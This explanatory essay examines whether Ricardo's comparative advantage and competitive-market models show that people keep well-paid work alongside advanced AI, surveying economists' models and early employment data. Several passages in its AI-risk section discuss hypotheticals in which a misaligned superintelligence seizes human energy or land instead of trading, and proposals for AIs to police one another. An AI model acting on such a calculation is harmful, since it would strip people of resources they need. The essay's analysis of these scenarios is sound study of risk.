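# Do basic economic models of trade and competition apply to advanced AI and to arguments about AI risk?

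## What do the models of trade and competition say, and what has been claimed from them about AI?

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The British economist David Ricardo published the classic account in 1817 to explain trade between nations, and textbooks on international economics still open with it. The model of a competitive market describes how competition among many buyers and sellers sets prices and wages. Some writers now use these models to argue that people will keep good jobs once AI outperforms them. Others use them to argue that a very powerful AI would trade with humanity rather than destroy it, or that competing AI systems would restrain one another. Critics accept the models' arithmetic but question whether the conditions they assume would hold for advanced AI.

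### A worked example

Suppose there are two kinds of work, designing things and repairing them. In an hour, an AI unit (a fixed amount of computing capacity with an AI system running on it) can make 100 designs or 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI unit has an absolute advantage in both, because it produces more of each in the same time.

An hour spent on repairs is an hour lost to designs. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

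| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Opportunity cost of one repair | Opportunity cost of one design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 100 | 50 | 2 designs | 0.5 repairs |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs | 5 repairs |

Whoever has the lower opportunity cost of producing a good has the comparative advantage in it. Here the person has it in repairs, despite being ten times slower at them, and the AI unit has it in designs. Neither side could have it in both, because each side's opportunity cost of a design is the reciprocal of its opportunity cost of a repair. If the two sides' opportunity costs were equal, there would be no comparative advantage and nothing to gain from specialising.

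If they trade at a price of 1 design per repair, the person can spend the hour on repairs and exchange all 5 for 5 designs, whereas an hour of designing would have yielded 1. The AI unit makes those 5 designs in 3 minutes, whereas doing the 5 repairs itself would have taken 6. Both gain, as they would at any price between 0.2 and 2 designs per repair. Below 0.2 the person would do better designing, and above 2 the AI unit would do better doing its own repairs.

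In an hour, the person does 5 repairs, which saves the AI unit enough time to make 10 designs. The person gives up 1 design to do the repairs, so the gains from trade are 9 designs per hour of the person's work. The price of repairs determines how the two split this gain.

| Price of a repair, in designs | Person earns per hour | Person's gain | AI side's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
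| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The same logic applies in ordinary workplaces. A May 2026 essay in Econlib, an online economics library and magazine, describes a master weaver in Lancashire who could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice but left the winding to an apprentice because the master's time was worth more at the loom.

In Ricardo's example, from the chapter *On Foreign Trade* (reprinted by Econlib), England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both. If the countries swap that cloth for that wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90.

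In the modern version of the model, where the price settles within the permitted range depends on the relative size of the two sides, as the trade economist Alan Deardorff explains in *The Ricardian Model* (2007). If they are roughly matched in size, demand for the two goods sets a price somewhere inside the range. If one side is too small to supply all that the world wants of its good, the larger side has to make some of that good as well, so the price settles at the larger side's own cost and the smaller side takes the whole gain. In the example, a few people among very many AI units would sell repairs at 2 designs each and earn the full 10 designs an hour. If people were so numerous that some of them had to make designs too, they would earn 1 design an hour. The model therefore favors a small human workforce, but 10 designs is only six minutes of one AI unit's output, and the result depends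 on the model's other assumptions.

### What Ricardo's result assumes

In these models, the number of workers on each side is fixed. Deardorff gives each country a set supply of labour that cannot cross the border, and Saylor Academy's *Ricardian Model Assumptions*, a textbook chapter, lists the workforce among the quantities set outside the model. Ricardo wrote that if capital and labour could move freely, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit from Portugal making the cloth as well as the wine. In his example, England keeps making cloth because owners of capital distrust foreign governments and people dislike leaving home. An investor choosing between equipping a human repairer and paying for another AI unit may have no similar reason to favour the human. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a late-2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises this problem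 with a web tool by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The tool divides tasks between 10 people and 10 AIs, and the post objects that nothing keeps the number of AIs at 10. The post also reports that Krier does not think comparative advantage alone will make AI go well.

In the example, both sides own what they have and are free to refuse a trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another LessWrong post, argues that "better off" in Ricardo's story means better off than each country would be on its own. The post then imagines an English dictator who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still do well to give each country the work in which it has a comparative advantage, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted for them. Similarly, someone who could command the person's labour in the example would still assign the person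 to repairs, but would keep all 5 of them, minus what the person's upkeep required. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job under slavery as well as under free exchange, but the gain to both sides comes from the right to refuse.

A closely related condition is that a party's only alternative to trading is self-sufficiency. Economists call what a party gets if it does not trade its outside option. An early post about AI, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example in which force is also an option. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, the AI gets its video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. The AI therefore gains more by trading than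 by leaving the person alone, and still more by taking the person's energy, unless something already protects the person.

Trade must also involve little friction. Deardorff assumes frictionless trade and the Saylor Academy textbook assumes free transport, though the textbook adds that the main results can survive some transport costs. In the example, the joint gain from an hour of human repairs is 9 designs, which an AI unit makes in 5.4 minutes. If explaining the job, checking the work and waiting for it took the AI unit more than 5.4 minutes per human hour, no price would leave both sides better off. A commenter on the post about horses makes the same point with a toddler who offers to cook the family dinner. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* applies it to a far wider gap in ability. It lists jobs that ants could usefully do for people, such as cleaning out pipes, and disputes the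 common view that their weakness is enough to explain why no one hires them. Ants cannot take an instruction or keep a bargain, so there is too much friction for trade. Whether a person would look like that to a much more capable AI is an empirical question that Ricardo's arithmetic can't settle.

The textbook model also treats labour as the only input, so the two sides never compete for land, energy or anything else. A person who sells repairs needs food and somewhere to live, but in the model a trading partner cannot outbid them for either.

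### What does not follow from it

Suppose a person needs the equivalent of 120 designs a day to stay alive. Working ten hours at the best possible price earns them 100. Trade has raised their income tenfold, from the 10 designs a day they could produce on their own, but they still cannot live on it. Ricardo's result still holds. Its calculation leaves out the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive, because the model assumes that the workers exist.

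The gains from trade need not be split evenly either. At a price of 0.21 designs per repair, both sides gain, but the person gains a twentieth of a design per hour and the AI side gains nearly 9. According to Econlib's essay, the theory shows that two parties benefit but not how they share the benefit. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that there would always be something people should do to maximise joint output, then asks what else they would need to flourish. *Why I'm worried about job loss* puts less weight on whether jobs will exist than on how many there will be, what they will pay, how much bargaining power workers will have and who will own the machines.

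Much of the debate mixes up three questions: whether trade would bring gains, how much people would earn from it, and whether the stronger side would trade at all. In the designs-and-repairs example, trade clearly brings gains, but the example gives only a range for people's earnings and assumes that both sides are willing to trade.

### The competitive market

To economists, a market is competitive when it has so many buyers and sellers that none of them can set the price. Sellers then push prices down to cost. In Ricardo's example, a merchant spends £1,000 on English goods, exchanges them for foreign goods and sells those for £1,200, a profit of 20 per cent. If the imports sold for more, other people would invest in the trade until the price fell and profit returned to its usual level. Cost here includes an ordinary return for the owner, so firms can stay in business but earn no extra profit.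 When firms find a cheaper way to make something, customers end up with most of the benefit.

The same bidding sets wages. The marginal product of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. If another hour of human work adds repairs worth 5 designs and the going wage is 3 designs, employers gain by hiring and outbid one another until the wage reaches 5. At a wage of 6, they would cut hours. Competition among employers therefore protects workers from getting much less than their work adds, but it doesn't raise what their work adds, so the wage can be very high or too low to buy food.

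Goods go to whoever will pay most for them, which depends on wealth as well as need. A market can therefore work as the textbook describes and still leave people without necessities, if someone richer has another use for the resources. The economist Noah Smith gives two examples in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post on the blog Noahpinion that he republished with clarifications in 2026. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, and nearby households sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops for distant buyers is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

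Finally, some deals harm people who are not party to them. If a repair shop fills the street with smoke and neither the shop nor its customers compensate the neighbours, the price of a repair is too low and the shop does too many. Economists call this unpriced effect on outsiders an externality. The usual remedies are a tax, a rule or a right to sue, all of which need a government or court able to enforce them. *Comparative advantage and AI* describes an extreme hypothetical case, in which an AI economy fills the planet with data centres and power plants and nobody has to pay for the effects on the temperature and oxygen that people depend on.

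The model also assumes that a seller who wants a rival's customers will cut prices or improve the product, not burn down the rival's shop. It assumes that someone outside the market enforces property rights and contracts.

### Three claims about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every economically valuable task people can do. A superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, including strategy and the use of force. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend and gives human welfare little or no weight. Definitions of misalignment vary slightly. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals that humans do not desire, so a misaligned AI could still care about people somewhat. The economist Henry Thompson assumes that it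 gives human welfare no weight at all.

Smith is the best-known proponent of the claim that jobs survive. He grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but holds that most people could still have well-paid work, provided that something limits the supply of AI labour without also limiting what people need to live. He calls such a limit an AI-specific constraint. His main candidate is compute, the computing capacity needed to run AI, which is finite at any moment. Smith offers this as a possibility, and he assumes throughout that people own the AI and collect its profits. The buyer of repairs in the example is then a firm or a person, bound by law like any other employer, so the question of force does not arise. Ricardo's result alone is not enough to support Smith's claim about earnings, because it is compatible with a wage nobody could live on.

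Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a superintelligence would trade with people, even if it wanted resources, was much stronger than they are, and did not care about them. He argues that it would stop short of taking everything under fairly weak conditions, and that the worst outcome occurs only if humanity cannot punish the AI, people cannot flee to a rival AI, and the AI gives no weight to the future. He concedes that where nobody can punish theft, the AI gains more from a single theft than from a purchase. His case therefore rests on what the AI would lose later by stealing now, which is a much older argument about bandits and kings and does not depend on Ricardo's law. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2024) objection that Ricardo's law never showed trade to be more profitable than taking the other side's land, a different challenge from the one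 Smith faces.

The science-fiction writer David Brin argues that rivalry among AIs would protect people. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he writes that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying, so we should "sic them on each other" and have them compete and inform on one another. For this to work, each AI needs a separate identity so that it can be blamed or rewarded for what it does. Brin (2026) argues from history that societies that spread power widely and let rivals hold one another to account have been far more creative and prosperous than those with one ruler. He allows that they may also be less stable, which is a large concession because he relies on rivalry to protect humanity.

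In the textbook market, competing sellers benefit customers by cutting prices, within a legal order that somebody else maintains. Brin's AIs would have to maintain that order themselves by watching one another, and people would be safe only if the AIs had reason to treat harming a human as an offence. *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives one such reason. Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree does not need the locals to share his values as long as they respect his property, and Hanson expects robots to respect people's property if the same law keeps the peace among robots and protects people. He expects people to have few useful skills to offer in that future and to live on what they own, so his argument gives little reassurance to people who own nothing and depend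 on their work.

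## Could people keep well-paid jobs if AI were better at every task?

Smith's argument in Noahpinion begins with a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than anyone he could hire. Marc still employs a typist, for the same reason that the Lancashire weaver left the winding to an apprentice. Smith says the typist has a job because there is only one Marc, and he has a limited number of hours in the day.

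For AI, the corresponding limit is compute. Smith imagines that one unit of compute (he calls it a gigaflop) can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but using the compute for medicine means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The doctor gives up very little, since nothing else she could do with the hour is worth close to $200. The total value is therefore highest, at $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient.

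Smith expects that if AI raised output per head to $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. This is a guess about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage. It also assumes that the customer can't get an equally good appointment from an AI for less.

The argument therefore depends on a constraint that applies only to AI. If a second unit of compute cost $50, its owner could use one unit for engineering and the other for the medical appointment, and the human doctor would be competing with better care at $50. Energy does not qualify as such a constraint, because people need it too.

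The original Noahpinion post of March 2024 drew so much criticism that Smith added a new introduction when he republished it in 2026. Most readers, he wrote, thought he had said people would definitely have good jobs however capable AI became, but he had only said it was possible. He now names scarce compute and restrictions on data centres' use of energy and land as two constraints that could make it happen. He favours some law imposing such restrictions. Jobs that depended on that law would require governments to pass it and keep it in force.

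### If compute gets cheap

Technologists who disagree with Smith often say he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He answers that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, so people spend more, which raises the value of whatever AI does best. This increases the opportunity cost of using AI for less valuable tasks.

We can test this with his own example. Suppose AI becomes 1,000 times more efficient, so that an appointment or engineering project takes a thousandth of a unit of compute. If more engineering is still worth as much as before, the human doctor is no worse off. But the most valuable projects probably get done first, so the next one may be worth much less, say $20. Suppose also that five human appointments do as much good as one AI appointment.

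| | At first | AI 1,000 times more efficient, engineering keeps its value | AI 1,000 times more efficient, engineering loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more piece of engineering | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Value of a unit of compute | $2,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of an AI appointment in lost engineering | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Most that a human appointment can earn | $200 | $200 | $4 |

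In the last column, a unit of compute is worth ten times as much as at first, which fits Smith's reply. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has work, but her pay has fallen by 98 per cent because the AI needs so little compute to replace her. Smith's reply shows that some human work stays worth doing, but not how much it pays. Pay depends on whether valuable new uses for AI appear as fast as AI gets better at replacing people.

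In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm facing the same choice gives a task to AI if the compute and the human checking together cost no more than the wage. A person therefore keeps the task only at a wage below *pk*/(*γ*(1 − *v*)), where *p* is the price of compute, *k* the amount the task requires, *γ* the AI's efficiency, and *v* the hours of human checking needed per hour of work replaced. This ceiling rises with the price of compute and falls as AI becomes more efficient. If the compute for an hour's work costs $20 and someone must spend six minutes checking the result, the ceiling is about $22. Restrepo (2025) finds in *We Won't be Missed* that, in the long run, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace a person's work.

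The economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) gives the most recent defence of Smith's side of the argument in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* He argues that as AI improves, firms want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Cheap labour also gives firms a reason to invent new tasks for people. This is a good argument that people would have work, but they would keep it because their pay had fallen. Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone were living at subsistence.

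### Work without enough to eat

Charles Dillon makes that possibility his main objection in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*. He points out that around 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished and that 78 per cent, about a billion people, cannot afford a healthy diet. In rich countries, employers would pay some people with cognitive disabilities much less than the minimum wage if the law allowed it. Poverty has many causes and these figures aren't about AI, but they show that a market economy can leave people without enough to live on.

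Dillon thinks a sufficiently capable AI would put everyone in the position of those disabled workers. If AI labour were cheap and new AI workers easy to start, the market wage for human labour should in theory approach zero. People could still live on pensions, a basic income or a share of AI profits, but comparative advantage wouldn't provide any of these.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues from history that people could keep well-paid jobs. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and telecommunications have brought each worker into competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every task. Less skilled workers remained employable, and their incomes rose a great deal as they specialised and traded with these new competitors. Tabarrok adds that workers have received roughly 50 to 60 per cent of national income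 for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over most of what people did in 1800. He argues that advanced AIs would also face limits, so they would specialise and leave some work to people.

The history does show that competition from more capable workers is not enough to make less capable workers' labor worthless. But each of those more capable workers took about twenty years to raise and had to eat, so no employer could add another for less than the cost of keeping a person alive. AI would remove that minimum if it cost less than a human worker's food and shelter. Tabarrok says his case is plausible and supported by history but is not a mathematical deduction, and that higher wages are not guaranteed everywhere.

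### Building more AI

In March 2024 the blogger Steve Newman emailed Smith to ask why someone who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing people, rather than putting everything into more chip factories. He later published the correspondence as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Smith's example compares engineering with medicine, while Newman considers another use of resources, making more AI.

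Smith replied that without an AI-specific constraint, the situation resembles the textbook economy in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. He did not know whether long-term investment could keep turning energy into more compute, because that depends on the technology. He had cited Rock's law, the observation that a chip factory's cost doubles every four years, as a hint that compute might stay scarce. Newman objected that the world could keep building factories even if each one cost more, and Smith agreed.

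They ended up agreeing on most of it. If there is a natural limit on the supply of AI, there should be plenty of work for people, and a legal limit on energy for data centres would have the same effect. Governments could also distribute wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, so that people wouldn't need jobs. If none of this happens, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman does not expect a natural limit. Even if there is one, it doesn't guarantee good pay. Compute is just as limited in the last column of the table, where the doctor earns $4.

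Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that opportunity cost works differently for AI. A person can't do two jobs at the same time, but an AI can if somebody starts another copy, so the cost of using it for a task is the cost of running the copy. If Marc could run a second Marc for less than the typist's wage, he would have the second Marc do the typing. Kulveit argues that if future AIs replaced human labour in general as efficiently as current ones replace dull copywriting, the model would be consistent with a price of labour 10,000 times below the minimum wage. For the US federal minimum of $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

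Hendrickson objects that new AI agents also need compute, so starting them raises the price of compute. He is right over a few weeks, because the number of chips hardly changes and each new copy takes compute from another use. Over several years, however, a high price gives chipmakers a reason to make more chips, and competition pushes the price back towards the cost of production. Smith's constraint therefore protects wages only while the supply of compute lags behind demand.

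### How scarce would compute be?

Krier's interactive tool assigns people work such as crafts and therapy, but it can't show whether they would keep well-paid jobs, because it fixes the number of AIs at ten. His forecast doesn't rest on the tool alone. He expects people working with AI to outperform AI alone for another 10 to 20 years, and argues that a person keeps a comparative advantage as long as adding them improves the result even slightly. In his view, this advantage ends when people only hinder the work, compute is highly abundant, the remaining bottlenecks are gone and nobody wants anything made by humans.

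After a discussion with Krier, Dillon built his own model, which he describes in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*. It covers only cognitive work, divided into five levels of difficulty. The user chooses how much of each level AI will be able to do and how fast, how much compute the work takes, and how much extra demand lower costs create.

In one of Dillon's scenarios, employment in 2030 is 28 per cent below its baseline, although wages for the harder work have risen. In a slower scenario, AI does most of the work by 2040, yet everyone still has a job and wages have kept rising. In the fastest, almost no human workers remain by 2034, and even then cognitive work uses well under the total supply of compute. Dillon concludes that scarce compute would protect jobs only if many extremely valuable tasks needed enormous amounts of it.

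The model is weakest in its estimates of compute per task. Dillon assumes that an AI needs about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) to do an hour of routine human work and 10 billion to do an hour of frontier research. He says he mostly pulled these figures "out of thin air and intuition". He also assumes that a firm has no reason to employ a person for a task that AI can do at a lower cost. Krier disputes this, arguing that the parts of a job are hard to separate and that the parts left to people may become more valuable. The model therefore shows only that Smith's constraint could exist and still be too weak to protect anyone's job, not that compute will be plentiful.

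### Why some workers might get no offer at all

In the argument so far, a person's pay could be tiny but never quite zero, but the costs of employing someone can push it to zero. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman points out that most jobs use valuable materials or equipment, and that AI may get more out of them. Suppose a worker handles one $1,000 part an hour and ruins one in fifty, while an AI ruins one in a thousand. On average, the person wastes $20 an hour and the AI $1, a difference of $19. If the person's labour is otherwise worth $4 an hour, the employer would lose $15 an hour by hiring them for nothing. One of Newman's readers replied that human workers would be cheap and AI prohibitively expensive, but in this example the employer wouldn't hire the person at any wage.

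Newman also counts the time spent on hiring and explaining. Kulveit adds that people may be unable to work at machine speed or follow AIs that communicate in a form humans can't read.

Whether it is cheaper to give a step in a job to AI or to a person also depends on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI even though a person has the comparative advantage in it. If AI does the steps before and after, letting it do all three and checking only the final result may cost less than stopping it so a person can do the middle one. Depending on the neighbouring steps, this can happen however large the person's advantage is.

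AI would affect some people more than others. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that employ both humans and AI, a worker with exactly the AI's abilities saves a firm the cost of one machine. Some workers do not take a job because every firm bids less than their outside option. In one numerical example, people who are good at production outnumber people who are good at coordination ten to one. As AI improves, wages fall for both groups. The producers leave employment, while the coordinators keep their jobs because they make the AI workforce more productive.

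For now, slow and inefficient organisations also protect workers. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* replies to the essayist David Oks, who argues that such organisations will delay the replacement of people. The reply accepts this as a strong argument for 2026 to 2029 but a considerably weaker one for 2030 to 2034, partly because new firms built around AI won't have the old firms' habits. Smith also worries about retraining. If AI took over doctors' work for ten years and the work then went back to people, medical schools would have withered in the meantime.

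### Employment data so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

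They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

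Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. According to a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

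*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI could affect the economy by 2030. In its mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In its most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and people still do the rest. The economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so total pay would still rise if the economy grew by more than a third over that period.

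None of this can settle a claim about AI that is better at everything, because employers still pay people largely for things AI can't yet do well enough, or for work that people and AI do better together. In Smith's scenario, employers would hire people only because compute was too valuable to spare, so we can infer little from today's wages about what they would pay then. In Noahpinion, Smith refers readers to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labour remains highly complementary to machines until machines take over the last task. Wages then drop suddenly, though not to zero. In such an economy, employment figures could look healthy until shortly before wages fell.

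## What would human work be paid once AI labour can be copied?

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models where wages would settle in an economy in which compute can do any kind of work and keeps getting more plentiful. In this model, a person ends up earning the value of the compute it would take to do their work. Measured in goods, that can be more than people earned before AI, even though wages as a share of output shrink toward zero.

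### Two ways to get work done

In Restrepo's model, output depends on how much of each kind of work gets done, whether people or computers do it. An hour of human labour counts as one unit of work. A computer needs *α* units of compute to do the same amount, where *α* varies by kind of work and is infinite for work that nobody knows how to automate. If people spend *L* hours on one kind of work and computers use *Q* units of compute on it, the amount done is *L* + *Q*/*α*.

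Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that the supply of compute, while limited at any moment, grows without bound. AGI here means that *α* becomes finite for every kind of work, so enough compute could replace anyone, though the cost might be far too high to make it worthwhile.

He covers physical work by treating the energy that machines use as part of compute. For therapy or nursing, he supposes that a great deal of compute could make up for the missing human touch. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the model, doubt that compute could replace athletes, whom spectators watch because they are human. They add that such exceptions may not matter much for growth, because output could grow without limit even if AI never did some kinds of work.

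Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are possible examples. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded, and suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

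AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy. The number of people is limited, so each additional unit of energy would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually it would be worth more than the compute needed to produce it, and AI would start producing energy too. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so only people may ever do some of it.

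### From compute saved to wages

In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and AI does part of every job. An hour of human work then frees *α* units of compute for use elsewhere. Ten people in a job where *α* is 3 do as much for the economy as 30 extra units of compute. We can therefore convert everyone's work into units of compute and add them to the actual stock of compute, which gives a single pool to divide among all jobs.

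Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work yields twice the output. Doubling the pool therefore doubles output, which gives

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the number of people and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute brings. The remaining term, *c*, is the compute that one person saves in whichever job saves the most. (If people have different skills, each skill has its own *c*.) In a competitive market, people earn what their work adds to output, so the wage is *A* times *c*.

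Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's value, so more machines can make an hour of human work more productive. In this formula their contributions are only added together, so another data centre increases output without changing what an hour of human work contributes.

People who do supplementary work not done by AI earn less than *A* times *c*, because employers would switch to compute if wages were higher. Restrepo thinks such jobs could be stable, but their pay cannot keep rising.

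In the designs-and-repairs example, an AI unit makes 50 repairs an hour and a person makes 5, so an hour of human repair work saves a tenth of an AI unit's hour. An hour of human designing would save only a hundredth, so people do repairs. An AI unit can make 100 designs an hour, and a person's hour is worth a tenth of that, so a person earns the equivalent of 10 designs an hour.

Suppose there are ten people, and customers want one repair with every design. Together, the ten people earn as much as one AI unit. They therefore earn half of all income when there is one AI unit, and about a thousandth when there are 1,000. Each person's pay is worth 10 designs an hour in both cases.

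### A very large trading partner

People have the comparative advantage in repairs, yet the AI units do both repairs and designs. This seems to contradict Ricardo, since trade should lead the AI to specialise in one kind of work and leave the other to people. Restrepo takes up this objection, treating AGI as trade with "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

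Restrepo answers that Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two countries to specialise. In *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides on the model, he asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be. Ten people can make 50 repairs an hour, so if 1,000 AI units made only designs, there would be 100,000 designs an hour but only 50 repairs.

So the larger country, here AI, makes both goods and its costs set the price, as in Deardorff's account of unequal partners. In the example, that price is 2 designs per repair. People get the whole gain from trade, but once AI makes both goods, adding more AI cannot raise the price, so a person earns the same with ten AI units as with ten million.

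Pay then depends on how AI's abilities compare across jobs. If AI became twice as fast at both designs and repairs, a person would save half as much of an AI unit's time, but that time would produce twice as much, so the person could still buy the same goods. If AI became 100 times faster at repairs alone, people would earn more by switching to designs, but their pay would still fall from 3.3 design-and-repair pairs an hour to just under 1.

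### Average wages and the labour share

Restrepo proves that average wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. He imagines moving a representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they would have produced in the old economy. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its people and compute, so the workers must earn at least as much outside as they would produce in the zone.

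In the example, a person without AI could spend 50 minutes of each hour designing and 10 minutes repairing, and produce 0.83 pairs an hour. As long as people can go back to doing both jobs for themselves, their pay cannot fall below this, however good AI becomes at either job.

Restrepo measures wages in goods, so his result can hold even though the doctor's pay per appointment fell from $200 to $4 as AI became more efficient. The cost of an AI appointment fell from $2,000 to $20, so one of her appointments now pays for a fifth of an AI appointment instead of a tenth. In his model, people and compute produce everything, so prices fall along with money wages. But food and housing also need land, which compute cannot simply produce.

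Restrepo says that his argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce. AI firms would compete with the zone without AI for land and energy. Average wages could then fall below their old level, and nothing in the model keeps them above subsistence. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also argues that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But someone who owns no land and lives only by working could still lose.

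Neil Thompson and colleagues raise a related doubt about materials such as rare earth minerals. They also question whether workers would receive the value their work adds, because the owners of AI might become rich enough to use political power to change how income is divided.

The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, goes to zero in Restrepo's model because machine computing power keeps growing and the computing power of human brains does not. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, from a 2023 estimate, and a single human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By this measure, machine capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the brains of eight billion people. But Restrepo cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the long run. The labour share would then be less than one part in 10²⁶.

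These figures use the brain's compute as an estimate of the compute that a person's work saves. If AI needs less compute than a brain to do the same work, the labour share falls sooner. The model also takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain how much compute would be worth building.

Wages can keep growing even as workers' share of income shrinks. In an extension of the model, AI also does research, which makes all inputs more productive. Restrepo's equations imply that wages then grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grew by 30 per cent a year and new ideas became harder to find at a certain rate (*β* = 3 in his notation), wages would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent, so workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

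### Why pay might rise and then collapse

Restrepo's baseline for comparison is an economy with no compute. Today's workers already have machines that do part of the work. Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would benefit from moving from there to full automation, and the example gives a reason to doubt that they would.

| What AI can do | What people do | A person's pay per hour, in design-and-repair pairs |
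|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Designs and repairs | 0.83 |
| Designs only, in any quantity | Repairs | 5 |
| Designs and repairs, in any quantity | Repairs, alongside AI | 3.3 |

When AI learns to design, designs become almost free and human repair work becomes the bottleneck, so pay rises sixfold. When AI learns to repair as well, pay falls by a third, to four times what people earned without AI.

Restrepo finds that the path of wages depends on what limits automation. If compute is plentiful and AI takes over each job as soon as someone works out how to automate it, wages can jump up and down, as they do in this example. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly. Pay in the example would then go from 0.83 to 3.3 and never reach 5.

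Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the rise and fall in more detail. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute each requires. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest.

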